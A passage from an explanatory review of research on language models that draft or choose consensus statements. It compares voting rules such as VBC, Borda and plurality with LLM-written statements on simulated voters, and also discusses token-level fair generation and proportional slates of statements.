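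The results for statements written by a language model are the least reliable, because the simulated voters may share the model's preferences. In a similar case, *Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, used simulated groups to find rewordings of policy proposals that would win more support. Simulated agreement rose, but the simulation had not matched real opinion well to begin with, so the thesis presents the result as a way to screen proposals and not as a forecast of public response. The same caution seems right for the results here.

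The simulated voters could be checked against real people fairly easily, because one person can read and rank twenty statements of two to four sentences each. If a few hundred Americans ranked the statements on abortion and marked those they could accept, the researchers could see whether real coalitions object to the same statements as simulated coalitions do, and whether anyone would sign the winning statement.

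## Language models compared with voting rules

In the simulated elections, the veto rule VBC chose the statements with the lowest critical ε, followed by Borda, Schulze, instant runoff and plurality. A language model that wrote a new statement did roughly as well as Schulze when given information about the voters, but it could fail badly when all the voters were conservative.

The scores are small, but they can be translated into numbers of voters. With 100 voters and 100 statements, two people who share a least favourite can block it. If k people rank a statement last, its critical ε is at least (k − 1)/100, so a score of 0.01 is as bad as two people ranking the statement last, and 0.10 is as bad as eleven. Any winner that scores below 0.01 has a score of 0 and is in the core.

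### Five voting rules

Each rule used 20 voters' rankings of 20 statements. The table gives the average critical ε of each rule's winners, measured against all 100 voters and 100 statements, and the share of those winners that were in the core. The last row is for a statement picked at random from the 100.

| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in elections | In the core |
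|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBC | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 97% |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | 90% |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 81% |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0063 | 0.0133 | 0.0086 | 0.0050 | 66% |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 | 0.0268 | 0.0142 | 0.0128 | 50% |
| Random pick | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 | 0.0103 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 | 70% |

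VBC chose a statement outside the population's core in only 7 of 232 elections, and the highest critical ε of any winner was 0.03. Some of this success is by design, because VBC always chooses from the core of the sample and the critical ε measures distance from the core of the population. The results are useful because they show that a sample of 20 voters and 20 statements represented 100 of each well.

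The five rules rank in the same order on all six topics. This is better evidence than any single difference, since many of the differences are very small. On healthcare, for example, Borda missed the core by 0.01 in two of 40 elections, and VBC missed it by 0.01 in one.

Schulze chose a statement outside the core in about one election in five, usually by a small margin. It can override a minority, as critics object, but this seldom did much harm in these elections. One exception was on abortion, where the percentiles that Chooi and colleagues publish imply that a Schulze winner scored 0.19, as bad as if 20 of the 100 voters had ranked it last. Borda's worst winner on abortion had the same score and was probably the same statement.

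Chooi and colleagues suggest Borda as a practical compromise, because it is easy to compute and explain and usually comes close to VBC. The theorems of Kondratev and Nesterov help to explain this closeness. With 20 candidates, a group must exceed 95 per cent of the voters to be certain of electing its favourite under Borda, the same threshold as under a rule that chooses from the core. Under Schulze, instant runoff and plurality, the threshold is 50 per cent. A majority therefore can't always impose its favourite under Borda, and the favourite gets 19 fewer points from each voter who ranks it last than from each voter who ranks it first.

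But Borda does not guarantee that a small group can block a statement. To be certain of blocking the statement it likes least, a group needs more than 50 per cent of the voters under Borda or Schulze, compared with 5 per cent under a core rule. Borda tends to produce good results but does not ensure them, as the 0.19 on abortion shows.

### Why plurality did worse than chance

Plurality had a higher average critical ε than a random pick on every topic. On the Electoral College topic, only 9 of the 40 statements plurality chose were in the core, compared with 71 per cent of all statements.

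Plurality can do worse than a random pick because similar statements split the vote. Suppose 100 voters choose among 20 statements, of which 19 are inoffensive compromises and one is partisan. Ten voters rank the partisan statement first and fifty rank it last. The other ninety first-place votes are split among the compromises, with at most five for each. Plurality elects the partisan statement, whose critical ε is at least 0.5 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.45. A random pick chooses it one time in twenty, so if the compromises all have a critical ε of 0, the random pick averages about 0.02.

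Divisive statements tend to be ranked first by some people and last by others. Plurality counts only first places, so it favours these statements, whereas a random pick does not. Each sample in the experiment had only 20 voters. If their favourites had been spread at random, the winner would typically have had about three first places, so a few voters could decide the result.

Kondratev and Nesterov show that under plurality with 20 candidates, a group needs more than 95 per cent of the voters to be certain of blocking its least favourite. For example, if 94 per cent of voters rank one statement last but divide their first places evenly among the other 19, each of those 19 gets less than 5 per cent of the vote. The statement they ranked last then wins if the remaining 6 per cent rank it first.

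Instant runoff should suffer less from vote splitting, but it can still eliminate a popular second choice early. Its winners also had a higher average critical ε than a random pick on two topics, the Electoral College and policing. Chooi and colleagues don't mention this result.

### Votes by real people

Chooi and colleagues repeated the comparison on four sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of voting data. One set contains participants' rankings of the four finalists in the Habermas Machine experiments. The order of the rules was the same, with Borda the best of the four familiar rules and plurality the worst. The plurality figures below are upper limits because the paper shows the results only as bar charts.

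| Votes | Random pick | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral Reform Society elections | 0.116 | under 0.06 |
| Polish local elections | 0.205 | under 0.01 |
| Habermas Machine statements | 0.163 | under 0.02 |
| Eurovision Song Contest | 0.163 | under 0.03 |

This check confirms the order of the four rules other than VBC on votes that no language model produced. It doesn't test VBC, because the rules had every ballot and every candidate, so VBC's winner was in the core by definition.

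The table also shows that plurality fell below chance only in the simulation, where a random pick was hard to beat. With real votes, plurality did far better than a random pick, because real lists include candidates that most voters dislike, and even plurality usually avoids them.

For the Habermas Machine, the choice of rule made little difference by this measure. On its data, the Schulze method averages below 0.02, compared with 0.163 for a random pick. With five voters and four statements, the smallest possible score above 0 is 0.05, and a lone dissenter can't affect the score. The average therefore doesn't show how often Schulze left one person out of five with the statement they liked least.

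### Statements written by a language model

In the next comparison, a language model wrote a new statement instead of choosing one of the 20. Chooi and colleagues tried four versions, which differ in what the model received:

- **Topic only:** the question and nothing else.
- **Statements:** the question and the 20 statements the voting rules chose from.
- **Rankings:** the question, the statements, and the 20 voters' complete rankings of them.
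- **Personas:** the question, the statements, and seven facts about each of the 20 voters, namely age, sex, race, education, occupation, political views and religion.

All four prompts instruct the model to write two to four sentences that represent "a reasonable middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives". None of them mentions vetoes or coalitions, so the experiment tests whether a model asked only for a compromise writes a statement that is in the core.

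| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.0103 | 0.0093 | 0.0080 | 0.0045 | 0.0085 | 0.0200 |
| Statements | 0.0055 | 0.0108 | 0.0090 | 0.0128 | 0.0168 | 0.0238 |
| Rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 0.0038 | 0.0025 | 0.0080 | 0.0095 |
| Personas | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0058 | 0.0105 |
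| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Random new statement | 0.0700 | 0.0100 | 0.0108 | 0.0100 | 0.0073 | 0.0110 |
| Random pick from the list | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 | 0.0103 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 |

Chooi and colleagues write that the models achieved a smaller critical ε than Schulze, instant runoff and plurality, and that VBC and Borda did slightly better than the models. Their results support this only in part. With rankings, the model beat Schulze on two of the six topics, abortion and policing, and beat Borda only on abortion. With personas, it beat Schulze on abortion and tied it on policing. Both versions beat plurality on every topic and instant runoff on every topic except trust in elections.

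The models may be slightly better than this suggests, because the scoring puts new statements at a disadvantage of up to 0.01. Wherever the version with rankings trails Schulze, the gap is smaller than that. The two random baselines give some idea of the effect, as a random new statement was in the core about 60 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for a random statement from the list. On this evidence, Schulze and a model that knows something about the voters perform about equally well.

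On trust in elections, every version did worse than a random pick from the list. The versions with rankings and personas did slightly better than a random new statement, which has the same disadvantage (0.0095 and 0.0105 against 0.0110), and the other two were about twice as bad as that statement. The averages for this topic and the environment seem to cover 40 elections for the writing models and 36 for the voting rules, so the comparisons on these topics are not exact.

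Showing the model the 20 statements without any information about the voters made the results worse on five of the six topics. This may be because the prompt instructed the model to write something different from the existing statements, most of which were already acceptable compromises. Avoiding them may have led the model to less obvious positions that more people dislike.

Chooi and colleagues conclude that a language model's idea of common ground is well aligned with the core. Their evidence comes largely from the abortion topic, where the models score between 0.003 and 0.0103, compared with an average of 0.07 for a random new statement. On the other five topics, the two versions without information about the voters often do no better than random statements.

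The measure is also one-sided. The experiment could show that a written statement was worse than the one VBC chose, but it could rarely show that it was better, because VBC's winners nearly always score 0, the best possible score. If VBC's winner scored 0 and every voter preferred a model's statement to it, both would still score 0. To find out whether writing a new statement has any advantage over choosing a good existing one, researchers would have to ask voters how strongly they agree with each.

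### Language models that choose from the list

Chooi and colleagues also asked the model to choose an existing statement. In three versions it chose from the same 20 statements as the voting rules, and in the other three from all 100. The rankings and personas again came from the 20 sampled voters.

| Choice from | Extra information | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in elections | In the core |
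|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 0.0038 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 | 0.0108 | 0.0103 | 0.0094 | 75% |
| 20 | Rankings | 0.0143 | 0.0365 | 0.0163 | 0.0085 | 0.0075 | 0.0056 | 67% |
| 20 | Personas | 0.0125 | 0.0028 | 0.0095 | 0.0195 | 0.0100 | 0.0067 | 77% |
| 100 | None | 0.0013 | 0.0050 | 0.0068 | 0.0055 | 0.0014 | 0.0053 | 79% |
| 100 | Rankings | 0.0593 | 0.0425 | 0.0055 | 0.0115 | 0.0114 | 0.0075 | 59% |
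| 100 | Personas | 0.0050 | 0.0023 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 | 0.0086 | 0.0039 | 83% |

Extra information made the model's average worse in 15 of 24 comparisons. Chooi and colleagues call the decline slight, but that understates some of the results. When the model chose from all 100 statements on abortion, giving it the rankings raised its average from 0.0013 to 0.0593, which is almost as bad as picking at random.

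It is odd that the rankings hurt, because VBC needs only rankings to find a statement in the core. The model may have looked mostly at which statement came first most often, and so behaved like plurality. The Electoral College results are weak evidence for this. When the model chose from 20 statements with rankings, the 99th percentile of its scores was 0.2088, the same as for plurality, so the two methods probably picked the same bad statements.

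Personas slightly raised the share of choices in the core but also raised the average critical ε, which means the choices outside the core were fewer but further from it on average. Perhaps a list of occupations and party labels helps a model rule out some bad choices but also leads it to guess wrongly about what people want.

The version given all 100 statements and no information about the voters did surprisingly well, with a higher average than Schulze and Borda on abortion and the same average as Borda on the environment. It had five times as many statements to choose from as the voting rules did, and its prompt, unlike the one for 20 statements, included an instruction to avoid "extreme or polarizing framing". The result shows that a model can often recognise an inoffensive statement from the text alone, at least when the voters are politically mixed and simulated by the same kind of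 model.

### Voters on one side of politics

To make the task harder for the models, Chooi and colleagues repeated the experiment with only conservative voters and then with only progressive ones. These are the average scores for conservatives:

| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBC | 0.0013 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
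| Topic only | 0.2775 | 0.0263 | 0.0050 | 0.0225 | 0.0843 | 0.0220 |
| Statements | 0.2313 | 0.0263 | 0.0178 | 0.0393 | 0.0230 | 0.0305 |
| Rankings | 0.1980 | 0.0295 | 0.0120 | 0.0215 | 0.0280 | 0.0048 |
| Personas | 0.1065 | 0.0088 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0065 | 0.0010 |
| Random new statement | 0.1360 | 0.1013 | 0.0418 | 0.0640 | 0.0153 | 0.0135 |

And these are the scores for progressives:

| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in elections |
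|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBC | 0.0000 | 0.0018 | 0.0000 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Topic only | 0.0185 | 0.0280 | 0.0113 | 0.0048 | 0.0035 | 0.0215 |
| Statements | 0.0095 | 0.0103 | 0.0058 | 0.0135 | 0.0108 | 0.0200 |
| Rankings | 0.0055 | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0093 |
| Personas | 0.0058 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.0143 |
| Random new statement | 0.2205 | 0.0130 | 0.0220 | 0.0532 | 0.0388 | 0.0120 |

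The paper also reports results for a random pick from the list, but they are identical for conservatives and progressives on all six topics, to four decimal places (0.1751 on abortion, for instance). Two different populations are unlikely to produce the same averages, so this is probably a copying error in one of the tables or a single baseline that the researchers used for both. The random new statement is therefore the safer comparison.

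The language model did worst on abortion with conservative voters. When it knew only the topic, its statements averaged 0.2775, about twice the score of a random new statement, and none of the 40 were in the core. Adding personas reduced the average to 0.1065 and put 25 per cent of the statements in the core. VBC averaged 0.0013, with 90 per cent in the core. Random new statements were in the core 42.5 per cent of the time, more often than those from the model with personas, but the ones outside the core missed it by much more.

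Chooi and colleagues report a significant decline in scores for the writing models in general. But for models given the voters' personas, the decline was almost entirely on abortion. Their scores on healthcare and the environment barely changed from the mixed population, and their scores on policing and trust in elections improved. These models could usually write a statement that conservatives would not block.

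### Training, political lean or the prompt?

Chooi and colleagues expected the models to struggle with groups of only conservatives or only progressives, because developers train them to suit the general population. The results on the Electoral College fit this expectation. The average for the model given only the topic roughly tripled, from 0.0093 with mixed voters to 0.0263 with conservatives and 0.0280 with progressives.

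On abortion and the environment, the pattern is different. On abortion, the model given only the topic scored 0.2775 with conservatives and 0.0185 with progressives. On the environment, it scored 0.0843 with conservatives and 0.0035 with progressives, which was better than its score with the mixed population. Training towards the general population would explain why conservatives fared so much worse only if the model learned a middle well to the left of the actual one.

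A political lean in the model's writing fits these two topics better. It would also agree with the study by Stray and colleagues, in which the default answers of four out of five models pleased liberals more than conservatives. The random new statements count against another possible explanation, that the simulated conservatives were simply harder to please. Those statements scored worse with progressives than with conservatives on both abortion (0.2205 versus 0.1360) and the environment, so progressives liked the model's statements in particular and were not easier to satisfy in general.

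Political lean doesn't explain all the results. On healthcare, the model given only the topic did worse with progressives than with conservatives, and on trust in elections, the model given personas did much worse with progressives. If there is a lean, it depends on the topic. On abortion, it may come from the idea of a middle ground itself. A typical compromise might keep abortion legal early in pregnancy and add support for mothers, and someone who opposes nearly all abortions would have to give up more to accept that than someone who supports abortion rights.

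The prompts are a simpler part of the explanation. The model was told to write a statement that could satisfy diverse perspectives, but not that all the voters were on one side. A model that knows only the topic can't tell that its readers are all conservatives, so it followed its instructions and wrote a compromise between left and right, when the group wanted one among conservatives. A neutral human mediator with the same instructions might have failed too. The missing information explains why personas helped so much, but not why the two camps differed.

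VBC has an advantage here that comes mainly from its list of statements, not from how it counts votes. If the researchers followed their usual procedure, the same conservative personas wrote those statements, so even a random draw of 20 would contain conservative compromises. The model had to infer that the group was conservative. Stating in the prompt that all the voters are conservatives would show how much of the gap comes from missing information, and repeating the test with models from other companies would show how much comes from this model's political lean.

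The problem could arise in practice, since five people at a table may well all be on the same side. The Habermas Machine is less likely to have it because its model reads each participant's opinion on the question, whereas a chatbot asked only for a neutral statement on a topic does not see those opinions.

### How reliably the models land in the core

A method can have a good average and still produce a few very bad statements, so the worst cases matter for a group that will see only one statement. With 40 elections, the 99th percentile lies between the second-worst result and the worst. The table combines the results for the two one-sided populations, which gives 12 pairs of topic and population, and counts the pairs whose 99th percentile was below 0.05.

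| Method | In the core, conservatives | In the core, progressives | 99th percentile below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBC | 97% | 98% | 12 of 12 |
| Topic only | 30% | 53% | 3 of 12 |
| Statements | 23% | 53% | 1 of 12 |
| Rankings | 43% | 75% | 6 of 12 |
| Personas | 63% | 72% | 10 of 12 |

A model with personas is fairly reliable if a slack of 0.05 is acceptable. It fails in two cases, abortion with conservatives, where the 99th percentile is 0.27, and trust in elections with progressives, where it is 0.11. The model with only the topic reached 0.50 on abortion with conservatives. A score that high requires at least half the voters to agree that at least half the list is better than the model's statement. If the statement must be in the core with no slack, even the best version fails more than a quarter of the time.

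Chooi and colleagues publish no percentiles for the writing models on the mixed population, but the averages limit how bad the scores can have been. The version with rankings averaged 0.0030 over 40 elections on abortion, so its scores add up to 0.12. At least 28 of its 40 statements must have been in the core, and none can have scored worse than 0.12. VBC had 38 of 40 statements in the core and a worst score of 0.02, both better than these limits.

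The models that chose from the list were less dependable than their averages suggest. The best version, which chose from all 100 statements without extra information, had a 99th percentile below 0.05 on four of the six topics with mixed voters. Schulze was also below 0.05 on four topics, Borda on five and VBC on all six. When the same model was given rankings, its 99th percentile reached 0.35 on abortion, about as bad as plurality's.

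### Stronger models

Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment or repeated it with a stronger model, although Chooi and colleagues have released their code and a software library for calculating the critical ε. They used gpt-5-mini because the larger model they considered, gpt-5.2, would have cost roughly ten times as much, and much stronger models have come out since.

The results with rankings are the most likely to change. A table of 20 voters' rankings of 20 statements contains everything needed to run VBC, and a current model that can write and run code could do so in seconds if the prompt asked for a statement that no group would veto. It could then try to improve the winning statement. It is harder to predict whether the failure on abortion would persist. A more capable model might infer from the personas what conservatives would accept, or it might follow the instruction to satisfy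 diverse perspectives even more faithfully.

A stronger model would not necessarily simulate the voters more realistically. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave language-model agents the initial answers of people in 100 real discussion groups. In the two most careful comparisons, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and the gap was larger when the models reasoned before answering. This evidence applies only loosely to the simulated voters, because Shao's agents talked to each other and the simulated voters do not.

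## Writing fairness into the statement, or writing several

Voting rules compare finished texts, so they can't influence what a language model writes. Blair and Larson try to build fairness into the writing, so that every participant's opinion affects every word. Fish and colleagues write a slate of statements rather than a single text, with different statements representing different groups.

### Choosing the words one at a time

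Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Blair and Larson treat writing as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. The state is the text so far, each action adds one token, and the process ends with a token that marks the end of the text. A language model that has read all the opinions proposes likely next tokens. The same model, prompted with only one person's opinion, then represents that person. The reward for person $i$ when token $a$ follows text $s$ is

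$$r_i(s,a)=\beta\log\pi_i(s,a)$$

Here $\pi_i(s,a)$ is the probability that person $i$'s model would have written that token, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The sum of the rewards over a statement is, up to the factor $\beta$, the logarithm of the probability that the person's model would have written the whole statement.

Blair and Larson illustrate this with one person who wants solar power, another who wants nuclear power, and a statement that begins "We should". They score each sentence by multiplying invented probabilities along it.

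| What the statement proposes | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy from a mix of sources | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Clean energy, with solar power first | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Nuclear power | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Waiting | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The mix of sources wins easily, but this is an easy case, because both people's models also like it best.

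### A lottery over statements

Blair and Larson prove a fairness guarantee only for a lottery, which gives each possible statement a probability and then draws one. A person's utility for a lottery $p$ is the average probability that their model gives to the statement drawn. The lottery they recommend maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities:

$$p^*=\arg\max_p\prod_{i=1}^{n}U_i(p)$$

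A product is zero if any of its factors is, so this lottery can't leave anyone with nothing. Earlier work on voting had shown that such a lottery always lies in the ex-ante core, where "ex ante" means before the draw. In this core, a coalition with 40 per cent of the people controls 40 per cent of the probability. Coalition S blocks a lottery $p$ if there is another lottery $p'$ for which

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(p')\ge U_i(p)$$

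holds for every member and is strict for at least one. In other words, the coalition would do better with its own share of the probability, even if its members got nothing from the rest.

This core and the proportional veto core can require opposite things. In the five-voter example, three people rank the statements A, M, B, Z and two rank them B, M, Z, A. Suppose everyone values their favourite at 8 points, M at 2, and the other statements at practically nothing. If the group adopts M, everyone gets 2 points. The three could instead put their 60 per cent of the probability on A, for an expected 4.8 points each, so they block M. The lottery with the highest Nash welfare draws A with 60 per cent probability, B with 40 per cent, and never M. But M is the only statement in the proportional veto core, since the two can veto A and the three can veto B. The lottery is fair before the draw, but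 it always selects a statement that some coalition could have vetoed.

With these preferences, M gets a place in the lottery only if people value it more than half as much as their favourite. This is hard when a statement's value is the product of its token probabilities. If each person's model assigns the tokens of M probabilities 2 per cent lower than those of their favourite, a 50-token version of M is worth only 36 per cent as much, and the lottery excludes it. The guarantee may therefore often lead to a random choice between partisan texts.

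The lottery is also hard to compute because it needs a list of every possible statement, and there are about 10¹⁵ of them even with just two options for each of 50 tokens. Blair and Larson suggest choosing among longer blocks of text, but the guarantee then covers only the statements those blocks can form. They prove that the resulting loss in Nash welfare has no upper limit, because the blocks may exclude the one statement everybody likes. They tested the lottery on an artificial set of 81 token sequences, and no coalition could block it. Coalitions could block both a uniform lottery and the sequence with the highest total utility, and they had more to gain from doing so as preferences became more polarised.

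### The least satisfied participant

Blair and Larson have no guarantee for a single statement. They try to maximize egalitarian welfare, the score of the person whose model finds the text least likely. Bakker and colleagues had tried the same lowest-score rule on predicted ratings. This rule gives one person a lot of power. If 99 people would rate a statement 7 and one would rate it 2, it loses to a statement that all 100 would rate 3.

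Picking the best token for the worst-off person at each step tends to produce hedging, because uninformative words don't commit the statement to a position. Blair and Larson therefore use two methods that look further ahead. Beam search develops several unfinished texts in parallel and keeps only those that score best for the worst-off person. Finite lookahead tries every short continuation, adds the first token of the best one, and repeats.

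They tested these methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine data: whether we live in a golden age of democracy, whether the UK should have stronger ties to Europe, and whether it is okay to use animals for food. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote the statements and represented the participants. The measure is perplexity, which is lower for more likely texts. A perplexity of 3 means that the probabilities the model gave the tokens have a geometric mean of one third.

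| Method | Perplexity for the worst-off participant |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, run by prompting Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

The lead is large, but the test uses the same model as the search and measures almost exactly what the search optimises. The original statements came from Chinchilla, and Blair and Larson acknowledge that this alone may lead Llama to assign them a low probability. Participants also hardly disagreed on two of the questions. All five wanted good or closer relations with Europe, and all four who were asked about animals thought eating them was acceptable.

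A second experiment, in Blair and Larson's appendix, is more informative. Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements for five scenarios. Blair and Larson then measured perplexity with Gemma and Llama, and had GPT-4.1 rank the six methods' statements from each participant's point of view. The last column gives each method's worst rank across participants, averaged over scenarios and runs.

| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
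|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Beam search came second when Gemma judged its own texts, but second to last when Llama judged them. GPT-4.1 rated it only slightly above the best of five samples. Widening the beam from four unfinished texts to eight worsened Gemma's perplexity from 7.84 to 12.56, probably because the search discards good texts too early. The simplest method, writing 50 complete statements and keeping the one with the best score for the worst-off person, did best on all three measures. So choosing among finished texts works at least as well as steering each token, provided there are enough of them.

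### Likelihood and agreement

A statement can have a good worst-off score and still contradict someone. On the question about democracy, two of the five participants answered with a plain yes, but one of the beam search statements begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". Those two participants would be unlikely to agree with that sentence, yet beam search had the best average score of any method on this question. A model may assign the sentence a high probability simply because it is fluent and repeats the question.

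Blair and Larson checked the measure against ratings by 42 people, each of whom had written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements about it. Llama's likelihoods predicted the ratings better when the prompt included more of a person's opinion, but Blair and Larson call the correlation "somewhat low" even with the full opinion. They also tested whether the probabilities change for the right words. When the prompt specified that it was morning, swapping spaghetti for pancakes in a sentence about food mainly affected that word's score. This shows that the model's probabilities reflect relevant details, which is necessary for the method but not enough to measure agreement.

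Having a model predict a person's rating directly seems to work better. When Fish and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on statements about abortion, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. The comparison between the two approaches is not like for like, because GPT-4o is a much larger model and saw how each person had rated four other statements.

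### How to write a fair slate

Fish and colleagues want a slate of $k$ statements to represent $n$ people in proportion to their numbers. Their condition, balanced justified representation, holds if each person can be assigned to one statement, with about $n/k$ people per statement, so that no group has a justified complaint. A group of at least $n/k$ people has a justified complaint if every member rates the same possible statement, on the slate or not, at or above a certain level, but rates their assigned statement below that level.

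The assignment has to be balanced because a slate could otherwise mislead readers about how common each view is. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia give the example of nine people who hold one view and one who holds the opposite. Balance requires the majority view to take up nine tenths of the slate, whereas without it, a slate that gives each view a single statement of the same length would pass.

The process for writing a slate is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice in each round and never revises it. Suppose ten people rate the four statements about speed limits from 0 to 6, and the slate has room for two:

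| Voters | A | M | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Four people | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

1. Each statement has to represent five people, so the process looks for the statement with the highest fifth-best rating. This is A, with a 6.
2. It assigns five of A's supporters to A and removes them.
3. One supporter of A and the four supporters of B remain. The fifth-best rating among them is 0 for A, 4 for M, 1 for B and 0 for Z, so the process adds M and assigns all five to it.

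The slate is A and M. The four can't insist on B because they are one person short of a full share.

To see why nobody can have a justified complaint, suppose that five people all rate some statement at least 5 but rate their assigned statements below 5. When the process assigned the first of them, all five were still available, so it could have chosen that statement, whose fifth-best rating was at least 5. The statement it chose instead must therefore have had a fifth-best rating of at least 5. That first person was among the five who rated the chosen statement highest, so they rated it at least 5, which contradicts the assumption.

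In practice, the number of possible statements is infinite, so a language model has to write the best one in each round. The model also needs the views of everyone remaining as input, which becomes impractical for large populations. Fish and colleagues prove that a random sample of participants is enough if people's preferences are not arbitrarily complex, and that the sample size needn't grow with the population.

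### Do people feel represented?

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans to explain their views on abortion, which took a median of 26 minutes. Their system, built on GPT-4o, turned the answers into a slate of five statements. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o all the answers at once and asked it to write a slate. Another 100 people then rated how well each of the ten statements captured their own viewpoint, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 of these people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

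| | Greedy process | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a complaint, using the other slate's statements | 5 | 9 |

Judging from ten statements, both slates meet the condition by a wide margin, since a complaint would need 20 people to break it. The ratings are high, especially for a divisive subject and for people whose answers the system had never read. The high ratings are mostly due to the slate format, because the more elaborate process raised the average by only 0.16 points. In an earlier study about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people said a statement on the slate captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly".

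Fish and colleagues also tested how well their system writes a single statement for a small group. They drew 1,000 random groups of four from the participants and scored each text by the lowest rating GPT-4o predicted any of the four members would give it. One generated statement beat all four members' own statements 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected if it were no better than theirs. The best of four generated statements did so 79 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 50 per cent on the same assumption.

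### When the model makes mistakes

The guarantee assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always writes the best possible statement. Boehmer and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that allows for errors, and they let organisers limit the slate's total word count instead of fixing the number of statements.

Suppose that predicted ratings can be off by up to one point and that the statements the model writes win at least 80 per cent of the supporters they could have won. With 100 people and five statements of equal length, the process then protects only groups of at least 25, instead of 20, and only against a statement rated more than two points below the level they could all have had. The protection may be weaker in practice, because the calculation uses the largest error in any prediction, and the average error in the abortion study was 0.93.

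These are worst cases, and in simulations with random errors the slates came much closer to the ideal than the theorem guarantees. Boehmer and colleagues also ran their system on patients' reviews of two kinds of drugs and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o, prompted differently from the version inside the system, scored the results from 1 to 6. On the Bowling Green data, the average score for a person's assigned statement was 3.54, compared with 3.06 when GPT-4o wrote the slate directly. The scores for the reviews were similar, between 3.39 and 3.87. No human rated these slates, so the results are weaker evidence about representation than those of the abortion study.

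Blair and Larson ran beam search on the same 41 residents' suggestions. It produced a single statement calling for more housing, public transport and mental-health services, better roads, and a more welcoming community. A statement that has to satisfy so many people easily turns into a list, which is similar to a slate but doesn't show who wants what.

### One text for several factions

The dissertation *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tests whether a single text can represent the factions within a political party. It covers 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties and 12 proposals that went to a popular vote from 2024 onwards. A language model simulated each lawmaker using their voting record and speeches up to 2023. In each of five rounds, another model wrote four candidate statements, the simulated lawmakers rated them, and only the one with the highest average rating became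 the basis for the next round.

The dissertation groups each party's lawmakers into factions by how they voted, and counts a faction as covered if its average rating is at least 3.75 out of 5. A text's coverage is the share of factions it covers, so small factions count as much as large ones. The table shows how often the model's statements clearly had higher coverage than the party's press release. For the second column, the simulation used the lawmakers' speeches on the proposal itself. The last column gives the correlation between the two sets of ratings for the press releases.

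| Party | Rated from past record | Rated from speeches | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | – |

The model's statements usually did better, but the comparison favours them. The simulated lawmakers who judged the texts had also given feedback on the model's earlier drafts, while the press releases were not revised this way and were meant to persuade voters. The low correlations for the Centre and the Swiss People's Party make the results for those parties hard to trust.

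A text with higher coverage doesn't necessarily reveal more disagreement. For example, the Centre's press release and the model's statement both oppose a proposed climate fund. The model's statement adds objections, such as the pressure on cantons and the duplication of existing funds, but doesn't suggest that anyone in the party supported the fund. The dissertation acknowledges that merging minority concerns into one voice can hide controversies from voters, and proposes that future statements list the points on which lawmakers disagree.

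### From one statement to several

The number of statements on a slate determines how much people have to compromise. For the ten people in the speed-limit example, the greedy process produces these slates:

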